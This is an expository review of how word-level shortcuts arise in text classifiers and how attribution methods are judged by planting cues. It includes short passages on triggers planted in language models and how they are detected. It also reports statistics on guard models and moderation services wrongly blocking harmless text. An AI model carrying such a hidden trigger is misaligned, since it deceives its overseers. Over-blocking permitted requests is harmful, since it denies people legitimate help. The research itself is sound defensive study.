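The z-statistic improves on pointwise mutual information by taking frequency into account. In SNLI it singled out common words with slight imbalances, such as "for" and "to" for neutral pairs and "there" for entailment. To see whether models pick up such imbalances, Gardner and colleagues gave one-word inputs to an ALBERT model (a smaller relative of BERT). For each label they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The high-z words raised the label's probability by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They acknowledge that single-word inputs are unnatural and may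 not reflect how the model treats the words in a sentence. *Jamp* (2023), which introduces a Japanese NLI dataset about time, used z to adjust the dataset's vocabulary and templates until few words predicted a label.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replies that there are different kinds of correlation between single words and labels. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label in sentences such as "the pizza was amazing". Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually leaves the label as it was, whereas changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers may dislike pizza, but hardly anyone uses "amazing" as a criticism. A classifier that relies on "pizza" is therefore much more likely to fail on new data than one that relies on "amazing".

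He also shows how demanding Gardner and colleagues' condition is. In a simplified version of his model, half of all sentences are positive, and writers negate the adjective in a share m of sentences, whatever the sentiment. Then

P(positive | "excellent") = 1 − m

If one sentence in ten contains a negation, "excellent" predicts a positive label 90% of the time, even in carefully collected data. The word would be uninformative only if writers negated half of their adjectives. Even then, replacing "excellent" with "terrible" would reverse the label of every sentence. Developers therefore cannot identify harmful correlations by counting words, and Eisenstein concludes that they need knowledge of the task to do so.

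*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) makes the distinction more precise with two probabilities. A word's probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if another suitable word replaced it. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would change that label to the one associated with the word. For a director's name such as "Spielberg", both are close to zero. For "not" in NLI, necessity is high but sufficiency is low, so a good classifier has to use the word but not rely on it alone.

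"Excellent" is the same kind of word as "not". The label of "The food was excellent" depends on it, but adding "an excellent car park" to a damning restaurant review would not make the review positive. The word's correlation with positive labels is legitimate, but a rule that labels every text containing it positive would be a shortcut. "Excellent" can receive a high score whether the classifier follows this rule or uses the word correctly in context. Replacing the word doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because a correct classifier should also change its prediction. As Joshi and colleagues point out, testing for reliance on such words requires texts that share the word but have different labels.

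Haraguchi and colleagues' F1 comparison is close to that test, and in it "Excellent" looks like a mild problem, much less serious than "worst". They suspect that RoBERTa relies on one strong opinion in a mixed review and ignores the rest. Capitalized "Excellent" usually starts a sentence, where "not" cannot come before it, so the result is little evidence of how RoBERTa handles "not excellent".

Gardner and colleagues grant that using "amazing" helps if the goal is only to classify reviews, but they object to treating the resulting accuracy as evidence of understanding. Someone who builds a benchmark has good reason to apply their test. For a developer with a working classifier, the test would flag thousands of ordinary words, making the actor's name hard to find among them. Eisenstein's question of whether changing the word should change the label is more useful to that developer.

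### False alarms in moderation filters

Reliance on keywords can cause filters for harmful text to block harmless text as well. Many companies now check a chatbot's prompts and responses with a classifier called a guard model. Researchers test guard models for this error with XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard model, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 4.80% of these prompts.

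Other recent models do worse. *PGuard* (2026) averages the false-alarm rates on XSTest and OR-Bench, another test of overblocking. The average was 6.12% for the best version of its own guard model, 13.63% to 15.35% for the other versions, and 17.38% and 22.41% for the competing models NExT-Guard and SIREN. On ordinary harmless text queries, the PGuard versions blocked between 3.69% and 5.05% on average. Most versions raised false alarms far more often on the test prompts than on everyday ones. Alarming words are a likely reason, but the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways. A direct measurement would compare each prompt with a version that replaces the alarming word, such as "kill" with "stop".

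The same fault appears on social platforms. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) examined AutoMod, the streaming site Twitch's filter. AutoMod raised few false alarms overall, and most came from one dataset, DynaHate. Nearly 73% of the wrongly flagged messages in that dataset contained profanity, which the audit attributes to overreliance on swear words. But DynaHate contains a lot of profanity, so the figure would be more informative if compared with the share of profanity in the harmless messages that AutoMod let through.

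Identity words still cause errors, years after Dixon and colleagues described the problem. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI and Amazon. They found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that argued against hate, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people.

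Keywords do not explain every false alarm. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) used a smaller model to sort harmless comments by whether they contained an offensive term, then asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to judge their toxicity. GPT-4o flagged a larger share of the comments with such terms, but roughly half of its false alarms were on comments without any.

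## Tests with planted shortcuts

When LIME gave the header word "Posting" a high score, Ribeiro and colleagues could see that the word had nothing to do with religion. But nobody had a complete list of the words the classifier used, so they didn't know how many shortcuts LIME had missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut. They add a cue to the training texts, make it determine the label, and check that the trained classifier follows it. If nothing else in a text could have led the classifier to that label, a faithful attribution method must rank the cue above every other word.

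### Three shortcuts and two checks

Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut, using invented tokens that appear nowhere in the original data:

- Single token: the text contains either #0 or #1, and that token determines the label.
- Token in context: #0 or #1 determines the label only if another invented token is also present.
- Ordered pair: the text contains both #0 and #1, and the one that comes first determines the label.

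The last two imitate cues such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" means little by itself or if the words are in a different order.

To make each planted example, the researchers drew a text at random from the original data, inserted the shortcut's tokens at random positions, and set the label by the rule, regardless of the text's content. These examples made each dataset 20% larger, so about one training text in six contained the shortcut. For the two-token shortcuts, they also added one of the tokens to some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the network could not rely on that token alone.

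They did this for SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. They trained two models on each version, a bidirectional LSTM with about 5 million parameters and a BERT model with 109 million.

Two checks established that the planted tokens were the ones an attribution method should identify. First, the classifiers correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new texts containing the shortcut. Second, classifiers trained on the original data labelled only 50% of the same texts correctly, so the rest of the text did not help. Accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three shortcuts, so a developer checking only that accuracy would have seen little sign of a problem.

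The random labels match the original labels about half the time. In those cases, the classifier could reach the label without the shortcut, for example by using the praise in a positive review. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only texts where the shortcut contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar.

### Precision at k and mean rank

Precision at k is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that are planted ones, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut:

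precision at k = (1/N) Σ |top k tokens ∩ planted tokens| / k

The sum runs over the N test texts, and k is 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the others. With two tokens, a precision of 0.5 can mean that the method finds one token in every text, or both in half the texts and neither in the rest.

Mean rank helps tell such cases apart. It is the average number of tokens one must read, from the highest score down, to reach all the planted ones. A perfect method has a mean rank of 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair. In the LSTM tests, a random order never had a precision above 0.10, and its mean rank on IMDB was between 120 and 162.

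### BERT and the LSTM favour different methods

The first table gives precision at k for BERT. Integrated gradients used the mask token as its baseline and took gradients of the logits. LIME used 3,000 samples and replaced removed words with the unknown token.

| Data and shortcut | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single token | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
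| SST-2, token in context | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Wikipedia, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Wikipedia, token in context | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Wikipedia, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
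| Average | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

The second table gives the same figures for the LSTM, with a zero vector as the baseline for integrated gradients.

| Data and shortcut | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single token | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-2, token in context | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
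| IMDB, single token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wikipedia, single token | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wikipedia, token in context | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Wikipedia, ordered pair | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The gradient norm has the highest average on BERT and the lowest on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. Only LIME does fairly well on both networks.

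Success on the simplest shortcut is also weak evidence of success on harder ones. On the LSTM, gradient × input found the single-token shortcut every time, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token-in-context shortcut on IMDB.

For BERT and the token in context on IMDB, LIME's precision was 0.77, but its mean rank was 97. It usually placed at least one planted token at the top but could leave the other so far down the list that a developer would never see it. On the LSTM, LIME had higher precision than the gradient norm for this shortcut (0.66 against 0.50) but a worse mean rank (82 against 22).

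### Settings that change the result

For integrated gradients on BERT, the baseline mattered most. With the single-token shortcut on IMDB, precision was 0.99 with the mask token as the baseline, 0.59 with a zero vector and 0.28 with the padding token. But on SST-2 the padding token did slightly better than the mask token (0.79 against 0.71), so no baseline was best everywhere. Computing attributions from probabilities instead of logits reduced precision for the single-token shortcut in Wikipedia comments from 0.69 to 0.27.

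LIME's precision rises with the number of samples. For the same Wikipedia shortcut, its precision on BERT was 0.67 with 100 samples, 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000. Precision also depends on what replaces a removed word. For the token in context on SST-2, it was 0.88 with the unknown token, 0.62 with the mask token and 0.63 with plain deletion. Bastings and colleagues point out that the mask token never appears while BERT learns to classify, whereas BERT does learn how to treat the unknown token.

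The way a gradient is reduced to a single number can make an otherwise good method useless. On BERT, the signed mean of each gradient on the logit scale gave a precision between 0.38 and 0.45, while the norm of the same gradients gave 0.87 to 1.00. Bastings and colleagues use this to explain why Pezeshkpour and others, who used the mean for both plain and integrated gradients, had found single-token shortcuts in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time. The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the mean found the single token in SST-2 41% of the time in Bastings and colleagues' own test.

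### Labels assigned at random

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) set up the data so that a classifier must use the planted cue to score well. They keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, so a two-class classifier that ignores the cue can expect an accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. With r = 0.5, that limit is 50%, and the chance of such a classifier reaching 97% on 1,000 test texts is less than one in 10^240.

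The text experiments used 12,000 beer reviews with random labels. Every article ("a", "an" or "the") became "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. A bidirectional LSTM with attention learned to label over 97% of new reviews correctly, so it must have used the articles. Faithful scores would put nearly all the weight on them. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than an even spread would give them. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%.

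A second experiment made the articles informative in only one half of each review. In the other half, it replaced all articles with the same word, chosen regardless of the label. When the first half was informative, one trained network put its attention almost entirely on the useful articles. That result alone could easily have led a developer to conclude that attention was reliable, but further runs did not repeat it. The useful articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. When the second half was informative, the useful articles received 12.0% on average, and the useless ones received about as much.

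An LSTM passes information from word to word, so high attention at one position can reflect a different word, as it can in the later layers of a transformer.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, in which a selector chooses some words of the text and a classifier receives only those words. When all the articles were informative, two versions of this design selected them almost perfectly, but at the lowest selection rate one version tended to choose the first few words of the review, though it still included some articles.

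When only half the articles were informative, the selectors still chose articles almost exclusively, but they missed some of the informative ones and included others that weren't. The problem was worse in the version trained by reinforcement learning. The design guarantees that the classifier used only the selected words, though it may not have used all of them.

Some shortcuts depend on a word being absent. If "the" always means positive, a network can learn to look for "the" and label every text without it negative. Zhou and colleagues therefore include in the right answer every place where a cue could have appeared. In their image experiments, scoring methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found a similar gap when they scored features inside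 a language model. The scores identified sentiment added to a sentence with an AUROC of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance, but reached only 0.520 for sentiment removed from it.

### When nobody knows which shortcut to look for

In all these tests, the researchers knew which tokens to check, but developers usually do not. Two studies of image classifiers examined what difference this makes.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) used the background as the planted shortcut in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They placed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified 97% of backgrounds correctly when there was no animal in the picture. They then compared heatmaps from 15 attribution methods, which score each pixel, with an ideal map that highlighted only the background. On a scale of visual similarity where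 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08.

A second ideal map gave much higher figures, from 0.78 to 0.98, but it incorporated each method's own scores for the background alone, so the figures partly measured each method's consistency with itself. Zhou and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They trained a classifier on this dataset and found that it did well with the background alone, the animal alone, or both. The 97% accuracy shows that the network could use the background, but not that it ignored the animal, so a heatmap that highlighted both might have been right.

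Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each classifier for sale. Across three types of heatmap, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the second classifier's heatmaps did not highlight the part they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected classifiers with other faults more firmly, mainly because the predicted labels were wrong, a sign that is missing when a shortcut leads to correct labels.

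Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, varied what people knew beforehand. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of images. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

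On hand X-rays, the heatmaps of networks that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to a map showing only the tag. The methods could confirm a visible cue that someone already suspected, but they worked poorly for the blur. They also produced false alarms. In the dog-breed task, plain gradient heatmaps resembled the tag-only map slightly more when the network ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on it (0.71).

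On X-rays without the tag, three of the four methods produced considerably different heatmaps for the two kinds of network, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39. This difference is little help to a developer, who normally has no sound network to compare with and could not tell from it that a tag was responsible.

In the study, 200 people then rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. Only some participants knew which kinds of cue to watch for. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defines in advance. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on the prediction. The table gives median ratings.

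| Explanation | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Shortcut, not told | Shortcut, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who knew about the cues and used TCAV gave the shortcut classifier a median rating below the middle of the scale. Explanations made the uninformed participants slightly more cautious, lowering their median from 4 to 3, but a 3 is not a rejection. Participants who used influence functions gave the normal classifier a 3 too.

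A word in a review is easier to recognise than a blurred background, so these results may be too pessimistic for text. But the underlying difficulty is the same, because no method can give the actor's name a high score if a developer looks at 50 reviews and none of them mentions it.

Comparing a model with clean ones can help find an unknown cue, as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows for language models. Its method measures how much fine-tuning changed what a layer computes for each token. Largely the same tokens stood out in two otherwise unrelated clean models, with a correlation of 0.78, because both came from the same base model. The researchers found the planted trigger only after comparing each token's figure with its usual value in a group of clean models. Most developers of text classifiers don't have such a group, though they could train one on other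 data.

### Cleaner than real shortcuts

The actor names that Eshuijs and colleagues planted in film reviews are a more natural test than the token #0. That token has no meaning outside the experiment, so a network learns everything about it from the planted examples. An actor's name already has associations from earlier training. It may also consist of several tokens and often appears more than once, so scores could be spread over all its tokens and occurrences.

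Planted cues also tend to be perfectly reliable, whereas an actor's name might go with positive reviews 90% of the time. Zhou and colleagues' calculations show why weaker cues make poor tests. They treat the planted cue and the original content as two players and compute Shapley values for accuracy. Let a(…) be the accuracy with only the listed information:

value of cue = ½ [a(cue) − a(nothing) + a(both) − a(content)]

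For a perfect classifier, a(cue) and a(both) are 1, and a(nothing) is 0.5. The original content gives an accuracy of at most r when r is at least 0.5, so the cue's share of the total is at least 1.5 − r. With random labels (r = 0.5), the share must be 1, and any lower score is an error. At r = 0.9, any share from 0.6 to 1 is acceptable, because the classifier may also have used the content. It is therefore hard to design a test with both a realistic cue and a single right answer.

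Bastings and colleagues report results from one training run per classifier, all on English texts with two labels. They tested only shortcuts made of particular words. A classifier could instead rely on the length of a review or on how many words a premise and a hypothesis share, and a list of high-scoring words would be a poor way to discover either.

Failure in a planted test is therefore more informative than success. A method that misses an obvious cue is unlikely to find a subtle one in the same network, but one that finds #0 may still miss an actor's name. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before examining the real model, developers do a "dry run" in which they train a model that must use a known cue and check that their chosen method finds it. The differences between BERT and the LSTM suggest that this test should use the same type of network as the real model and a cue as close as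 possible to the suspected one.

### Planted cues in language models

The results for BERT might not hold for language models. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, trained two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, to answer with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". Both versions responded to the word every time. The first kept its general abilities, but the second was trained much more heavily, which cut its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from about 50% to 8%. The table shows the approximate share of the positive scores that fell on the trigger word.

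| Method | Light training | Heavy training |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The order of the methods was the same for both versions, with integrated gradients last. But on the lightly trained model, the more realistic one, even occlusion put almost none of the score on a word that controlled the response. Lee and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps "Bumfuzzle" consists of several tokens and the model still responded to the word with one of them missing, so that each token scored low, like "great" and "superb". They did not test the gradient norm, the best method for BERT.

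In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. Their prompts contained one decisive example among several ambiguous ones, instead of a planted word. In one task, "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh" could mean either adding two letters or doubling the number, while "vvv → vvvvv" fits only the first rule. A faithful attribution method should rank that third example highest. With ten examples in the prompt, a random guess would be right 10% of the time.

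Hiding each whole example in turn, a form of occlusion, generally worked best. Among the gradient methods, the norm usually did best, as it had on BERT, and integrated gradients did worst on all six tasks. The comparison was not quite fair, though, because Ye and colleagues scored only the correct answer for integrated gradients but scored the difference between the correct answer and the wrong one for the other methods.

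Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models. Asking the model to name the most informative example worked better on larger models, but less well as the number of examples grew. For some tasks, no method was reliable.

Even occlusion often failed to find the decisive example. With the smallest Gemma model, it ranked that example first 92% of the time in the adding-or-doubling task but only 50% to 56% of the time in four others. Ye and colleagues attributed this to the models' default rules. In one of those four tasks, the model had to choose a letter either by its position or because it differed from the rest. Without the decisive example, the model got 98.0% of the questions right when position was the correct rule and 0.5% when it was not. So for about half the questions, the example didn't change the answer, and a low score for it was accurate. Default rules don't explain all the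 failures, because in another task the model only mildly preferred one rule and occlusion still succeeded just 51% of the time.

The default rules also show a weakness in the second of Bastings and colleagues' checks. Without the decisive example, the model's overall accuracy in the letter task was about 49%, which looks like guessing. Only the separate figures for each rule show that the model didn't need the example half the time. Researchers who plant a cue should therefore check accuracy without it for each label or rule.

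Combining scores over many tokens can also hide a signal. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) plants invented facts in training documents and tests whether methods can trace a model's answers back to those documents. The evidence in a document was concentrated in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole text diluted it, so the paper recommends combining only the highest scores.

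Developers of new attribution methods for language models don't always test them with a planted cue. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) tested a gradient method on six models by removing tokens, and its best variants beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Because the test had no planted shortcut, it doesn't measure how often the method would miss one.

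## Where word scores mislead

When no planted shortcut is available, researchers usually test word scores by removing the highest-scoring words and checking how the prediction changes. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values also remove words to calculate their scores. Both the test and these scores therefore depend on how a classifier reacts to texts that nobody would write.

### Unnatural inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain the difficulty with a very simple case. Someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then scores each word by replacing it with the mask token:

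score(word) = p(word) − p(mask)

Here p is the probability of the predicted label. The classifier's training data for the task never included a lone mask token, so p(mask) depends largely on the classifier's random starting values and training settings. Suppose p("superb") is 0.9 in two training runs, but p(mask) is 0.1 in the first and 0.8 in the second. The word then scores 0.8 in the first run and 0.1 in the second, although both classifiers give the same output for it.

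Hooker and others objected earlier that when removing a word lowers a classifier's confidence, nobody can tell whether the missing word or the strange input caused the drop. Hase and colleagues reply that the drop is a fact about that particular classifier. They object instead that people expect a word score to reflect what the classifier learned from data, when part of the score reflects accidents of training.

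Their remedy is to add a damaged copy of every text to the training data. The copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label. Average accuracy over six datasets fell by 0.7 percentage points, but BERT's accuracy on damaged NLI pairs rose by up to 22.9 points. What replaced the missing words also made almost no difference after this training, whereas it made a large difference for ordinary classifiers. On SST-2, for example, BERT was up to 10.45 points less accurate with zero vectors than with mask tokens.

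Training on shortened texts has drawbacks that the accuracy figures don't show. It produces a new classifier, so the resulting word scores don't help a developer who needs to know why an existing one made a mistake. It might also strengthen a shortcut. When a training copy keeps only one word in twenty, an actor's name may be the only informative word left, so the classifier is more likely to learn it. Feng and colleagues trained on shortened texts for the opposite purpose, to lower their models' confidence when little evidence remained.

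Pham and colleagues doubt that the problem is serious for occlusion. They damaged the input to BERT classifiers in different ways and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the classifiers lost. MultiRC is a dataset of questions about passages of roughly 300 tokens, and e-SNLI is a version of SNLI in which people highlighted the important words.

| Damage | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
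| One token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One token replaced by BERT's suggestion | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| About half the tokens deleted, as in LIME | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Deleting one token lowers accuracy only a little, and using a more natural replacement instead is hardly better. LIME's samples lower accuracy much more, though some of that loss is legitimate because they remove half of the evidence. Accuracy is a coarse measure, since it changes only when a label flips. In Kim and colleagues' example, replacing the comma lowered the probability but did not change the label.

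When Pham and colleagues filled the gaps in LIME's samples with words from BERT, the scores improved slightly but consistently in tests that retrained the classifier. The scores did not match the words that people had highlighted any better than before.

### Judging scores by deleting words

Two measures of faithfulness have become standard since DeYoung and others defined them in 2020. Let R be the set of highest-scoring words and p the probability of the label that the classifier gave the full text. Then

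comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without R)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(R alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words should lower the predicted probability a lot, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words should lower it little. In the review "A dull film, though Eastwood is in it", the classifier gave "negative" a probability of 0.88, which fell to 0.38 without "dull", so the comprehensiveness of "dull" is 0.88 − 0.38 = 0.50. If the classifier gave "negative" a probability of 0.92 when shown only "dull", the word's sufficiency would be 0.88 − 0.92 = −0.04, meaning that the classifier was more confident without the rest of the review. Researchers usually average each measure over several sizes for the set of words counted as important, such as 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text.

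These measures are circular when the scoring method also removes words. On the probability scale, the occlusion score of "dull" is 0.50, the same as its comprehensiveness. Occlusion therefore always picks the best single word by this measure, even if the classifier's response to a missing word has nothing to do with how it classifies normal reviews.

Pham and colleagues showed that the circularity can determine which method scores better. They compared plain deletion with input marginalisation, which averages over BERT's predictions for a missing word. They tested each method once by deleting the highest-scoring words and once by replacing them with BERT's top prediction. The figures are the classifier's remaining probability, so lower is better.

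| Data | How the test removes words | Input marginalisation | Plain deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| SST-2 | replaces them | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI | deletes them | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| e-SNLI | replaces them | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method scores best on the test that removes words the same way it does. Kim and colleagues reported only a test that replaces words using BERT, and did not include plain deletion among the methods they compared, so their result favoured their own method.

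Search methods are the most circular because they directly optimize the metric used to judge them. Hase and colleagues tried many subsets of the text and kept the one with the best comprehensiveness or sufficiency, rather than scoring individual words. Choosing subsets at random and keeping the best beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, and a more careful search did even better. On an ordinary SNLI classifier, the careful search reached an average sufficiency of −1.65 percentage points, meaning that a few words made the classifier slightly more confident than the whole sentence pair did. For a classifier trained on damaged texts, the average was 14.16 points. Much of the apparent success on the ordinary classifier came from finding fragments on which it was overconfident, like the one-word questions that Feng and colleagues produced.

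### Removing words and retraining

Hooker and others proposed a way around unfamiliar inputs in 2019, called remove-and-retrain or ROAR. It has four steps:

1. Score the words of every training and test text.
2. Delete the same share of each text, starting with the highest-scoring words.
3. Train a new classifier on the shortened training texts.
4. Measure its accuracy on the shortened test texts. A larger fall means that the method had found more informative words.

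The new classifier was trained on texts with gaps, so texts with gaps now resemble its training data. Pham and colleagues ran the test on SST-2, training five classifiers for each entry. Without deletions, accuracy was 92.6%.

| Share of words deleted | Random words | Plain deletion | Input marginalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.2 | 74.6 | 76.2 |
| 20% | 87.8 | 68.9 | 70.1 |
| 30% | 85.6 | 67.9 | 66.5 |

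Both methods found far more informative words than random selection did. The only statistically significant difference between them was at 10%, where plain deletion did better. There was no significant difference in a version of the test that replaced words with BERT's suggestions.

Another check replaced the classifier's last layer with random values, which should change the scores completely. On SST-2, plain-deletion scores changed sign 71% of the time and input-marginalisation scores 62%. Part of the input-marginalisation score evidently comes from BERT rather than the classifier.

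ROAR can misjudge scores when a classifier relies on shortcuts, because it measures what a new classifier can learn rather than what the original one used. Suppose a classifier relies on actors' names and ignores words such as "dull". Faithful scores highlight the names. When the names are removed, the new classifier learns from "dull" instead and stays accurate, so the faithful scores look poor. Scores that wrongly highlighted "dull" could do better on the test. ROAR also evaluates a method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the explanation of a single prediction is right.

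### Comparing with random scores

A high comprehensiveness score means little unless random highlights score lower. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained BERT on one set of reviews and applied it to others. They rescaled comprehensiveness and sufficiency to run from 0 to 1, with higher values better for both. They expected attribution methods to score lower on unfamiliar reviews, but in many cases the methods scored higher.

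The scores of random highlights often rose too. For a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, the sufficiency of random words was 0.23 on Yelp and 0.41 on film-review sentences. Gradient × input and integrated gradients also scored 0.41 on those sentences, no better than random words. Only attention multiplied by its gradient beat random highlights on every combination of training and test data. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend judging a method by how far it exceeds a random baseline. This is especially important for developers looking for shortcuts, because shortcuts fail on unfamiliar data.

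Random scores also exposed a fault in a newer measure for language models. Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024 to avoid abrupt deletions by keeping each word with a probability equal to its score. A word with a score of 0.9 survives nine times in ten, and one with a score of 0.1 survives once in ten. If D is how far the model's next-token probabilities move after this treatment, and D₀ how far they move when every embedding is zero, then

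soft sufficiency = (D₀ − D) / D₀

or 0 if the result is negative. But a method with generally high scores keeps more of the text, and the more text survives, the less the output moves.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured this effect on IMDB reviews with Llama. Six established methods kept between 8 and 21 words on average and had soft sufficiency between 0.032 and 0.089. Random scores kept 80 words and reached 0.132. Only Grad-ELLM, their own combination of gradients and attention, did better than random scores, reaching 0.138 while keeping 62 words.

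Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the text. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep half of the words on average. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which keep about 36%. The words' ranking doesn't change. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and combine the results.

After the correction, random scores had the lowest average soft sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral. Soft comprehensiveness, which removes high-scoring words instead of keeping them, is still unreliable. On SST-2 with Mistral, random scores did better on this measure than all eight attribution methods. Grad-ELLM had the best average soft comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead on Llama depends on one dataset, BoolQ, where it scored 2.398. It scored below 0.8 on every other dataset, and without BoolQ, three other methods have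 higher averages.

### Disagreement between methods

Developers often try several explanation methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always did so, and 21 had often seen the explanations disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the sizes of the scores could not be compared across methods.

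Krishna and colleagues defined measures of how much two attribution methods agree. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that the two methods have in common. Rank agreement is stricter and counts only features in the same position on both lists. For an LSTM that sorted news sentences by topic, they compared the top 11 words, a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, while feature agreement reached 0.61 between plain gradients and gradient × input.

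The rank agreement figures overstate how much the methods disagree. If two methods order all words identically except that one puts a comma first, every other word moves down one place and rank agreement is 0, even though ten of the top 11 words are the same. However, two random orderings of a 44-word sentence would have an average feature agreement of 0.25 among the top 11 words.

In a second study, participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations for predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. In 86% of responses, people either chose between the explanations by an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

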